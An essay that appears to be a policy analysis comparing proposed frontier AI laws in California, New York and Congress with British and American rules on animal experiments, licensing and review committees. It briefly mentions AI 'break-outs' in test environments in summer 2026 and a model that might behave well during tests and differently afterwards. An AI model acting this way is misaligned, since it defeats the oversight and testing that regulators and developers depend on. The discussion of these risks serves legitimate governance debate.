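The usual argument against stopping is that a company that stopped on its own would hand the lead to whichever rival worried least about safety, and a country that stopped might hand it to China. The Trump administration was keen to win the race with China. Coxon told Axios that the companies' fear of China and of each other sometimes seemed excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. Callender's demand for a treaty answers the argument more directly, because a treaty could bind rivals too, but it would need a reliable way to detect cheating. A freeze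 in the United States alone would not answer the argument.

Other critics doubt that the danger justifies such measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people could control it with familiar tools such as audits and monitoring. They warned that restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They wrote before the break-outs of summer 2026, which suggest that the monitoring then in use was not good enough. Their point about concentrated power still stands, and applies to strict licensing as well as a freeze.

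Some politicians want AI safeguards that don't slow the technology's development. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has drafted AI legislation, says regulation must keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation".

### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws make the previously voluntary safety framework a legal requirement. The table draws on The Paypers' summary in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and takes California's thresholds and fines from the text of SB 53.

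| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | The developer must publish one | The developer must publish one |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
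| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including when it uses a model internally. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also protects employees from retaliation for reporting such dangers.

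If a developer's framework promises to test before release whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, California can fine the developer for skipping the test. But if the framework sets a low standard and the developer meets it, the state has little to enforce. Under the British Act of 1876, by contrast, Parliament wrote the restrictions that scientists had to follow.

The two laws grant modest legal powers. Neither requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading system, though a company might fear the publicity more. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so campaigners cannot enforce it. Victorian campaigners faced a similar barrier after 1876 because they needed the Home Secretary's consent to prosecute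 a licence holder.

Other states are adding to these duties, and Illinois will require outside audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

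On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increased with the developer's size and included assessing risks, publishing information about models, hiring independent auditors and reporting incidents. The sponsors wanted one national standard instead of differing state laws.

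House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have independent organisations evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would leave stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator decided which models were dangerous.

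The revision gave the bill more legal power but may have lost it Republican support. Obernolte had not formally joined it by 4 December, although Trahan said they were still talking. Congress also had two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them, this time with Democrats in control.

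### Did protest produce these laws?

The timing is evidence against the campaign having produced the two state laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had written a tougher bill in 2024. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academic experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow many of their recommendations. Advocacy organisations with expertise in AI policy, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. Reichstadter began his first hunger strike in the last weeks before the bill passed, when most of its contents were settled.

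New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before most of the protests described above. PauseAI had already held its early protests in London, and Stop AI its first blockades at OpenAI, but both were small and far from New York. Members of groups such as PauseAI may have written to legislators in either state, which could have helped. But experts and professional advocates were much more visibly involved in the drafting than protesters were.

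The original FRONTIER Act also came before Coxon's resignation and the launch of Irreplaceable. Its sponsors spoke of rapid technical progress, catastrophic risk, clear rules for companies and American leadership. Nothing in these statements suggests that the sponsors were responding to a protest, though politicians do not always give their real reasons.

There is better evidence that the September warnings affected Congress. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut urged people to read Coxon's statement the day after it appeared. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026) linked the bipartisan activity to public alarm in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

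The resignation probably made existing proposals more urgent rather than creating them. Two days after the resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. They are unlikely to have agreed on one from scratch in two days. On 3 September, five days before Coxon spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

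Hashim and colleagues see a large change over the autumn, from vague statements that something must be done to detailed bills, and from overriding state laws to leaving them alone. The protests happened during those months, but so did the resignations, further debate about the summer's break-outs, an election campaign and the release of more capable models, and nobody has yet separated their effects. In articles for Transformer, Trahan and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran both based their arguments on voters' worries about AI. Protest may have added to those worries but was not their only cause.

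No public evidence shows that the walkout, the marches or the hunger strike changed a clause in any of these laws or bills, but they may still have had an effect. Historians learned from Cabinet papers, opened decades later, that letters from the public had helped the Home Office win parliamentary time for the 1986 Act. Comparable records from Congress and the White House are not open yet.

### 1875 and 2026

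In both years, insiders damaged their own field's case for governing itself. Klein did so by accident in his testimony to the Royal Commission, while Coxon and Hubinger spoke deliberately and to the public. Klein's evidence was stronger in one respect, because he described what he was already doing to animals, whereas the AI researchers described what they thought might happen.

Reformers and abolitionists have divided earlier in the campaign against AI than they did in the campaign against animal experiments. In 1875 Cobbe was still asking for regulation. Some campaigners against AI already want regulation, others a temporary freeze, and others a permanent end to the research. They have not yet had to decide whether to accept a law that lets frontier research continue, but they would have to if the FRONTIER Act came close to passing.

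The rival bills also differ more than Henniker's and Playfair's did, since both of those allowed painful experiments under licence. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop some research, while the FRONTIER Act would supervise it. If Congress follows the British pattern, it will settle the details with people who accept that the research will go on, and the demand for a freeze will mainly make their proposals look moderate. Congress may not follow that pattern, because voters seem more sympathetic to slowing AI down than the Victorian Parliament was to banning vivisection.

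Late changes to a bill can matter as much now as they did in August 1876. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul over the following months. The amended law has no such ban and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

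## Licences for people, projects and places

The 1876 Act required scientists to hold a licence, plus certificates for certain kinds of experiment. The 1986 Act, which Britain later amended to match the EU directive of 2010, requires separate licences for the person, the project and the establishment where the work happens. Each guards against a different problem: the researcher may be clumsy, the experiment may be pointless, or the building's heating may break down.

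The figures in the table come from the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*.

| | Personal licence | Project licence | Establishment licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | One person to carry out certain procedures on certain kinds of animal | A programme of work, with its procedures, species and numbers | An institution to keep animals and host experiments |
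| Main safeguard | Training, then supervision until the holder is competent | The harm-benefit test | Legal responsibility for facilities, staff and veterinary care |
| In force at the end of 2024 | 13,311 | 2,315 | 134 |
| Granted in 2024 | 2,164 | 472 | 2 |

A personal licence cost £329 a year in 2024–25 and an establishment licence £1,007. The Home Office intends these fees to cover the regulator's full cost, which gives the regulator its own income. However, they fell short of its spending in each of the five years to March 2024.

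### One project from draft to decision

Suppose a university neuroscientist wants to use mice to test a treatment for multiple sclerosis. She plans to give them experimental autoimmune encephalitis, a disease that partly or completely paralyses their hind legs. Her university has an establishment licence and she has a personal licence, but she cannot start until the Home Office licenses the project.

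Smith and colleagues describe how a neuroscientist applies for a project licence. She drafts the application with the university's animal welfare experts, revises it to satisfy the local review committee, and then submits it to the Home Office. There an inspector, usually a vet with research experience, must be satisfied that the plan follows the three Rs. As refinements, the neuroscientist might promise to replace the bedding of paralysed mice with a cloth pad that gives them better grip, put food on the cage floor and warm the cage from below.

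She also has to state how badly the mice could suffer. The categories are mild, moderate, severe and "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. Dunn (2021), in *Brexit*, explains that the old rules rated a project by its overall suffering, so a project could count as moderate even if a few animals suffered badly. Now a project is classed as severe if even one animal may suffer severely.

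The inspector then applies the legal harm-benefit test, deciding whether the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment justifies the animals' pain and distress, taking ethical considerations into account. The law provides no scale for comparing a mouse's paralysis with the chance of a treatment that might help patients years later, so the inspector has to use judgement. For the most sensitive projects, such as severe procedures on dogs or primates, the Home Office also consults an independent advisory body, the Animals in Science Committee.

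If the Home Office grants the licence, it lasts for up to five years and the researcher cannot renew it. It limits how much each mouse may suffer. She must notify the regulator as soon as possible if a mouse's suffering exceeds the limit or is likely to, or if she breaks another of the licence's controls. Licence holders sent in 2,466 such reports in 2024, slightly more than one for every project licence in force. When a severe project or any project on primates ends, the Home Office and the local committee receive an assessment of what it achieved and how much it harmed the animals.

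The regulator aims to review a new application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex, and to review each revised version within the same time. An ordinary application returned for revision twice could spend 120 working days, nearly six months, at the Home Office. According to Smith and colleagues, getting a project licence often takes up to 12 months in all. They suggest that the Home Office approve more standard procedures in advance, as it already does for breeding genetically altered animals, so that inspectors don't have to keep assessing essentially the same plan.

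At the end of 2024 the licensing team had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors. The Home Office granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments that year, or about 168 decisions per inspector, more than three a week. That leaves little time to investigate whether a promised benefit is realistic.

### Does the Home Office ever refuse?

The annual report gives no figures for refusals, withdrawn applications or average decision times. Critics argue that refusal is rare and that officials accept inflated claims about benefits. Part of their case is that applicants write the arguments for their own projects. Dunn also quotes David Thomas, a lawyer who advises the campaign group Cruelty Free International, as saying that researchers publish results only when it suits them and rarely publish negative ones. If so, an inspector who reads up on a field will think it more successful than it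 is.

Outsiders have trouble checking these licences. Section 24 of the Act forbids the Home Office to disclose information it received in confidence. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (now Cruelty Free International), which Cobbe founded, asked Newcastle University for two licences that covered experiments on primates. The university spent three years and £250,000 resisting before a tribunal ordered it to release redacted copies. The Home Office's *Non-technical summaries* (2024) describe projects in plain language, but the Home Office publishes them only after it has granted the licence, when it is too late to object.

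Official scrutiny has also been slow. The Animals in Science Committee examined a sample of licences and made recommendations in 2020. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit (2025) replied in March 2025 and apologised for the delay.

Dunn cites more direct evidence from Sweden, which applies the same EU directive. Researchers there looked at 18 reviews by animal ethics committees and judged that only four dealt satisfactorily with harm and benefit. The sample is small, and the Swedish committees may be worse than the British inspectors.

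The 24% rise in active project licences in 2024, which Cruelty Free International points out in *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*, is weaker evidence than it looks. New grants rose only from 460 to 472, so most of the increase must have come from how few old licences ended that year.

Defenders reply that refusals are the wrong thing to count, because weak applications are changed or dropped before anyone has to refuse them. The procedure that Smith and colleagues describe supports this. Applicants must act on the local committee's comments before submitting anything, and then on the inspector's, sometimes over several rounds. But Smith and colleagues go too far when they write that the robustness of the process "cannot be questioned".

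Refusals were also rare in the 1880s, when the scientists' Association vetted applications and had largely captured the licensing system. A low refusal rate could therefore reflect either a strict regulator that gives early advice or a lenient one. Publishing first drafts alongside the final licences and counting withdrawals would help distinguish the two.

The Home Office has refused to license whole categories of work. It stopped licensing research on great apes in 1997 and cosmetic tests in 1998, and Dunn notes that it could do this without new legislation. This is one of the main attractions of licensing for campaigners, because a minister under pressure can end a practice quickly, although a later minister could also bring it back without asking Parliament.

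### What an AI licence could cover

A British drug company needs a project licence before it gives a new compound to rats, and a medicines regulator's approval before it sells the drug. A government that wanted to license frontier AI could also intervene at several points, though no single control would cover everything.

| What needs a licence | What the regulator could examine | Dangers it would miss |
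|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff and safety procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company; changes that other firms make to a model |
| The training run | Its size, purpose and safeguards | Abilities that nobody predicted; improvements made after training |
| Use inside the company | Tests of the trained model | Accidents during training and testing; theft of the weights |
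| Release | Tests of the model and of its protections against misuse | Anything that goes wrong before release |

A licence for the developer would resemble the British establishment licence. The law would have to say which developers it covered. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, counted anyone who trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations as a frontier developer. Such developers had to report to the government but did not need a licence. Training runs of this size are hard to hide because they need large data centres. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that more efficient algorithms could let many smaller organisations build frontier models, and a fixed threshold would miss models that needed less computing.

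A licence for a training run is closest to a project licence because the regulator would decide before the work began, but the regulator would know less. A neuroscientist can describe what she will do to her mice and roughly how ill they will get, whereas a developer often discovers what a model can do only by training it. The model's capabilities can also change afterwards, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools.

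A licence for internal use would cover the period in which a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Trahan's office published, covered harm that could begin in this period by defining catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Storage matters because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, an unreleased model is dangerous if someone steals its weights, whereas a failed drug that stays on the shelf poses little risk.

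Of the three kinds of licence, personal licences would probably add the least to AI oversight. In an animal laboratory, one trained person carries out a procedure such as an injection, whereas AI models are built by large teams, with some of the work now done by the models.

### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would rely on independent verification organisations to evaluate such models.

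SB 53 and the revised FRONTIER Act don't require companies to seek permission first. Under MONITOR, a company would have to wait for government approval, as a British scientist must before experimenting on animals.

Around the beginning of June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That would still be a large legal change, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary review and a president can cancel one.

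If developers chose and paid the verification organisations, those organisations would have a reason to be lenient. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, said he was attracted to the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, comes closer to this because it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models directly.

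A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the evaluators run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the agency's capacity to keep up limits how strong such a check can be.

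The 1876 Act had a similar weakness, since a certificate took effect after a week unless the Home Secretary objected. Under the 1986 Act, the scientist has to wait until the Home Office grants the licence. A shortage of inspectors therefore delays research instead of letting experiments go ahead unchecked, which gives scientists a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. AI companies might lobby for a bigger CAISI for the same reason, or they might lobby to abolish the approval requirement.

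### Approval on the model of medicines

The best-known precedent for MONITOR is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage.

The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the company needs approval, the regulator can require it to run the tests in a particular way. The company will also test more, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. Most of the company's profit comes from new products, so it has to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. AI developers should have the same incentive, because they depend on a steady supply of new models.

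Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the rest of the system would transfer so easily. The FDA can identify each drug and its maker, knows which harms to look for, and can see that the tests are happening. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and a trial with enough patients shows how common it is. Nobody has such statistics for AI catastrophes. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, as regulators did before the 2008 financial crisis, when stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

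Oversight of AI companies is also limited. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to follow through once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell still don't rule out approval for AI. The American law of 1906 let the government remove drugs only after they were on sale. Later laws added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could learn what to test for in AI the same way, starting with lighter rules such as duties to report incidents. Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning has a serious drawback if regulators first learn of a danger from a catastrophe. California's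 reporting rules, which took effect after they wrote, may supply some of the experience regulators need, but drug regulators took decades to build up theirs.

### Would licensing protect the largest firms?

Critics of licensing fear that it would keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Ezell agree that large companies can more easily afford the staff and paperwork. They also point out that the main cost of approval is the testing before the decision, so the licence fee would hardly matter.

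One reply is to exempt small companies. The federal draft of June 2026 covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would protect most start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded company that had not started selling anything, however dangerous its model. A threshold based on computing power would avoid that problem. Building a leading system is so expensive that the extra cost of a licence would probably deter few companies that could afford to compete.

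Anthropic circulated a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Leading companies might be expected to ask for strict licensing if it benefited them greatly, so the draft is some evidence that it doesn't. But one company's lobbying cannot settle the question, and a large firm might still welcome mild rules that burden its smaller rivals.

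A more convincing form of the objection is that a licensing agency might come to find a concentrated industry convenient and have little reason to help newcomers. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when an industry has only a few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them.

### Judging benefits and dangers in advance

Animal research shows that a licensing system can operate without reliable forecasts of benefit. Inspectors cannot predict where a discovery will lead, and neither could the Littlewood Committee. But they can usually estimate the harm, because vets know how most procedures affect a mouse. For frontier AI, both harm and benefit are uncertain, so a regulator that applied the British harm-benefit test would have to guess at both.

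A licence can still set limits without a forecast. The neuroscientist need not predict how ill each mouse will get, because her licence states how ill a mouse may get and requires her to report any that gets worse than that. An AI licence could let a company train a model until it reached a stated level of skill at hacking, for example, and then require the company to stop and report. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them.

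Such limits depend on accurate measurements, which are harder to get for AI because testers can miss an ability that a model has, whereas a technician can see that a mouse has stopped eating. A short licence with a fresh review at the end would help correct mistakes, though five years, the British maximum, would be far too long for AI.

### Does approval at release come too late?

The break-outs of summer 2026 began in test environments, so a licence required only for release would not have prevented them. In September a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

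Supporters of MONITOR could answer that most people who might misuse a model get access to it only at release. A company that expects a strict review also has a reason to be careful earlier. This works for dangers that would show up in the review, such as help with making weapons, but does little about a model that causes harm inside the company before anyone has applied for approval.

A better reply is to add an earlier control, as drug regulation does. The FDA requires all drugs under study in the United States to have its approval as an "investigational new drug", even before a company seeks to sell them. The AI equivalent would require developers to get permission before using a model internally, and again before releasing it.

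The SAFE AI Act would move in this direction by having government evaluators test models before internal use. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would authorise federal evaluators to ask companies how much of their AI development is done by AI systems, including work that no human reviews, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. It would also have them test whether a new model can do AI research by itself. The government would learn more about what happens before release, but asking for information is a much weaker power than withholding a licence.

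Earlier control would need evaluators who could keep up with daily work inside the companies, and it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. It would also take time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

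## Review committees inside research institutions

A government office cannot easily monitor a laboratory's daily work, and the United States left most of that monitoring to the laboratories. A British scientist needs a project licence from the Home Office, while American scientists usually need approval from an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), which their own university or company appoints. Congress made these committees compulsory in 1985, after two scandals over experiments on monkeys and baboons. AI companies could copy this part of animal regulation quickly because some already have internal groups that review new models.

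### The dog trade and the law of 1966

In 1965 a Dalmatian called Pepper disappeared from a family's yard in Pennsylvania and later died during experimental surgery at a hospital in the Bronx. That July, Representative Joseph Resnick introduced a bill to license and inspect dog and cat dealers and the laboratories they supplied. Few members of Congress took much interest until *Sports Illustrated* told Pepper's story in November. Early in 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a Maryland dealer's farm. The National Research Council's *Regulation of Animal Research* (2004) also credits the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group under Christine Stevens, with helping to get the law passed.

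President Lyndon Johnson signed the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act on 24 August 1966. It regulated the sale, transport and handling of dogs, cats, primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, but not their treatment during experiments. The public was angry about stolen pets, and many hunters supported the bill because their dogs had gone missing. People could want the trade regulated without objecting to the research it supplied, so the law had wide support but did not restrict experiments.

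### Silver Spring and Philadelphia

In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, where the psychologist Edward Taub had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' arms to test whether the animals could learn to use limbs they could not feel. Pacheco photographed filthy cages and untreated wounds and took the evidence to the police, who seized 17 monkeys that September.

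A judge convicted Taub on six counts of failing to provide proper veterinary care. After a second trial, only one conviction remained, and Maryland's highest court overturned it in 1983, holding that the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. Like the RSPCA's failed prosecution after the Norwich demonstration, the case showed campaigners and legislators a gap in the law. Taub's research later contributed to a treatment that helps stroke patients regain the use of an arm.

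In May 1984 the Animal Liberation Front broke into a head injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and stole about 60 hours of the researchers' own videotape. The tapes showed a machine jerking baboons' heads violently enough to damage their brains, and staff joking about the injured animals. PETA edited the tapes into a short film. In July 1985 about a hundred protesters occupied offices at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. After four days the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, suspended the laboratory's funding.

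Congress passed two laws before the end of the year. One required a review committee at every institution that received money from the Public Health Service, the group of federal agencies that includes the NIH. The other amended the 1966 law, by then called the Animal Welfare Act, to require a committee at every research facility that used the animals it covered. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) describes the scandals as the direct cause of the growing public concern that Congress was responding to. The scandals probably explain the timing of the laws better than their design. Funding rules had called for animal committees at universities since the 1970s, so Congress had a model that scientists already knew and could accept.

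### How an American committee works

The institution chooses the committee's members. The Animal Welfare Act requires at least three: a chair, a vet with experience of laboratory animals, and someone who represents the community, has no other connection to the institution, and does not use laboratory animals. Public Health Service rules require at least five, including a scientist who has worked with animals and a person whose main concerns are not scientific, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy. One person may fill both the non-scientific and the outside roles. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* warns that someone in that position can easily feel intimidated.

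A scientist who wants to use animals submits a plan, known as a protocol. According to the National Research Council, it must contain:

- the reasons for using animals, and for the species and number chosen
- the drugs or procedures that will prevent or reduce pain
- an account of how the scientist searched for alternatives to painful procedures
- an account of how the scientist checked that the experiment would not needlessly repeat earlier work

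The committee can discuss the protocol at a full meeting or, if no member asks for one, leave it to a single designated member. That member may approve the protocol or ask for changes but cannot reject it, because a refusal requires a meeting. Johnson, Brown and Hickman explain in *Is 'duplicative' really duplication?* that only the committee as a whole can withhold approval, and that even the chair has no special power to do so.

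Committee members inspect the animal rooms twice a year. If researchers depart from their approved protocol, a majority at a meeting can suspend the work, and the institution must report the suspension to the Department of Agriculture and any federal agency funding the research. Managers may cancel a project the committee has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has rejected, so a committee of employees can block research their employer wants to do.

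The system has a large gap because the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, even though mice and rats are the most common laboratory mammals. Public Health Service rules protect these animals, but only at institutions that take federal money. A private company that experiments only on mice and funds its own research may therefore not need a committee.

### The advisory committee in Britain

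The Home Office made local review compulsory around the turn of the century. The present British committee, the Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body (AWERB), advises on projects, supports the staff who care for the animals and promotes the three Rs. It can hold up an application until the scientist improves it, but the Home Office decides whether to approve it. The committee must include people responsible for the animals' care and, where experiments take place, a scientist. The Home Office encourages but does not require institutions to include independent members.

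*Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (Davies, 2021) compares who may permit an experiment in Britain and the United States, and whose knowledge counts in running it. In Britain, a central authority gives permission, and vets, animal care staff, scientists and others all have a recognised say in how the animals live. In the United States, local committees give permission, and the laboratory vet has most of the authority over welfare.

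The two countries also prefer different kinds of standard. European rules tend to specify things that anyone can measure, such as cage size. American rules tend to describe a result, such as an animal that grows and behaves normally, and let the vet judge how to achieve it. Supporters of the American approach say that fixed numbers often lack scientific support and leave no room for new evidence. Critics reply that a standard based on results reveals a problem only after an animal has suffered, and that it requires trust in the local vet. An AI committee would face the same choice between fixed limits, such as limits on a model's internet access, and a general duty to keep the model under control.

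### Do committees make consistent decisions?

If committees apply a common standard, two of them should usually reach the same verdict on the same experiment. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested this with a random sample of 50 American committees. Each submitted three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and a second committee also reviewed them. The second committee could approve a protocol, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or reject it.

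The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved of a proposal, the other usually approved it. Agreement was no better than chance even for the most severe procedures, according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a commentary published the same year. Reviewers also found serious faults in 61% of the 150 protocols. They thought these protocols were hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why the scientist needed that kind and number of animals.

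The second reviews tended to be harsher, which explains only part of the disagreement. Hansen and colleagues report that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols. With so little variation in the first verdicts, a low correlation with the second verdicts does not prove that decisions were random. A committee may also have good grounds to trust a protocol that gives little detail if it knows the laboratory well. But this would not excuse the quality of the documents, and critics of the system worry about committees trusting their colleagues.

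### Who sits on them, and what they discuss

Hansen and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain membership lists from the 25 institutions that received the most NIH money in 2010. Four lists were too incomplete to use. On the other 21, the average committee had 23 members, of whom 67% were animal researchers, 15% veterinarians, 10% outsiders and 8% non-scientists from the same institution. Animal researchers chaired 93% of the committees. One university's list included no outside member, although the role is compulsory.

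Some of the study's authors worked for PETA, but the figures come from the institutions' own filings. Because these committees decide by majority, the study shows who could win a vote. It did not test whether committees with more outsiders decide differently, and other research gives reason to doubt that adding outsiders alone would change much. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite evidence that scientists can dominate the discussion even when all groups have equal representation, because much of it concerns science that the others do not know. In Sweden, laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside must make up half of each committee, and in Australia they must make up a third.

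The topics committees discuss may matter as much as their membership. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies published since late 2012. Committees paid most attention to refinement, especially for primates, and to reducing the number of animals used. In one survey, American members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals, but three studies of application forms, decisions or meeting transcripts found that committees considered such alternatives only occasionally. Committees also discussed harm more often than benefit. Some members said their institutions had told them to concentrate on limiting harm and not to consider a project's value to society.

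American law partly explains this, because it does not require committees to apply the harm-benefit test that British inspectors use. An American committee can comply fully with the law without ever deciding whether an experiment is worth doing.

### What government audits found

Approving a protocol achieves little if nobody checks that researchers follow it. In December 2014 the Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Agriculture, reported after visiting 29 research facilities that some committees were not adequately monitoring experiments. The department could therefore be less sure that scientists were following their protocols and that animals were receiving basic humane care. According to the Dallas Observer, the same audit showed that inspectors cited 531 of 1,117 facilities for inadequate review and monitoring between 2009 and 2011. Some committees had approved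 protocols that did not describe how the scientist would limit pain to what was unavoidable.

Vets at the department's inspection service, APHIS, had made similar complaints to the agency some years before. They named the search for alternatives, the review of painful procedures and the monitoring of researchers as weak points, and estimated that 600 to 800 facilities had struggled with the search for alternatives. APHIS still recommended refining the system rather than overhauling it.

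In July 2026 a government vet cited Utah State University because its staff had killed 82 naked mole rats by a method that was not in the approved protocol (Goplen (2026), in *Inspection Report*). Staff had killed the animals over eight days the previous autumn. The vet classed the violation as critical.

Better figures come from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which does animal research at about 75 sites. Its committees must review continuing projects regularly, and in 2011 the department began counting how often they missed the deadline. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, found that the share of lapsed reviews fell from 5.6% in 2011 to 2.7% in 2015. Researchers kept working during 47% of lapses in 2012 but only 7% in 2015. The cause is uncertain because nobody compared these sites with sites where lapses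 weren't counted, but committees probably took more care once a national office was tracking their failures.

### The work done before a vote

Defenders of committees, like defenders of British licensing, say that refusals are rare because scientists improve or drop weak proposals first. Azilagbetor and colleagues add that funders have often already rejected the weakest projects, and that committees reviewing research on people also approve nearly everything.

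Sweden provides some evidence that committees improve proposals. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* summarises a study of committee minutes from 1989 to 2000, which found that members approved 18.1% of applications only after changes. Most of the changes were refinements, so the reviews probably reduced some animals' suffering. The figure excludes any improvements that scientists made beforehand because they expected questions.

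The neuroscientist Lawrence Hansen, lead author of the membership study, is not satisfied by this defence. In his view, committees were meant to make ethical judgements but have restricted themselves to "reworking the details" of protocols, according to a report by RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Azilagbetor and colleagues see a related danger in what they call "modify for approval". Each change makes the experiment less harmful and so easier to accept, but the benefit stays just as small or even shrinks.

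Both sides have a good case because they judge committees by different aims. Committees are somewhat effective at making approved kinds of research less painful. There is little evidence that they stop experiments that should not happen, and American committees have no clear instruction to try.

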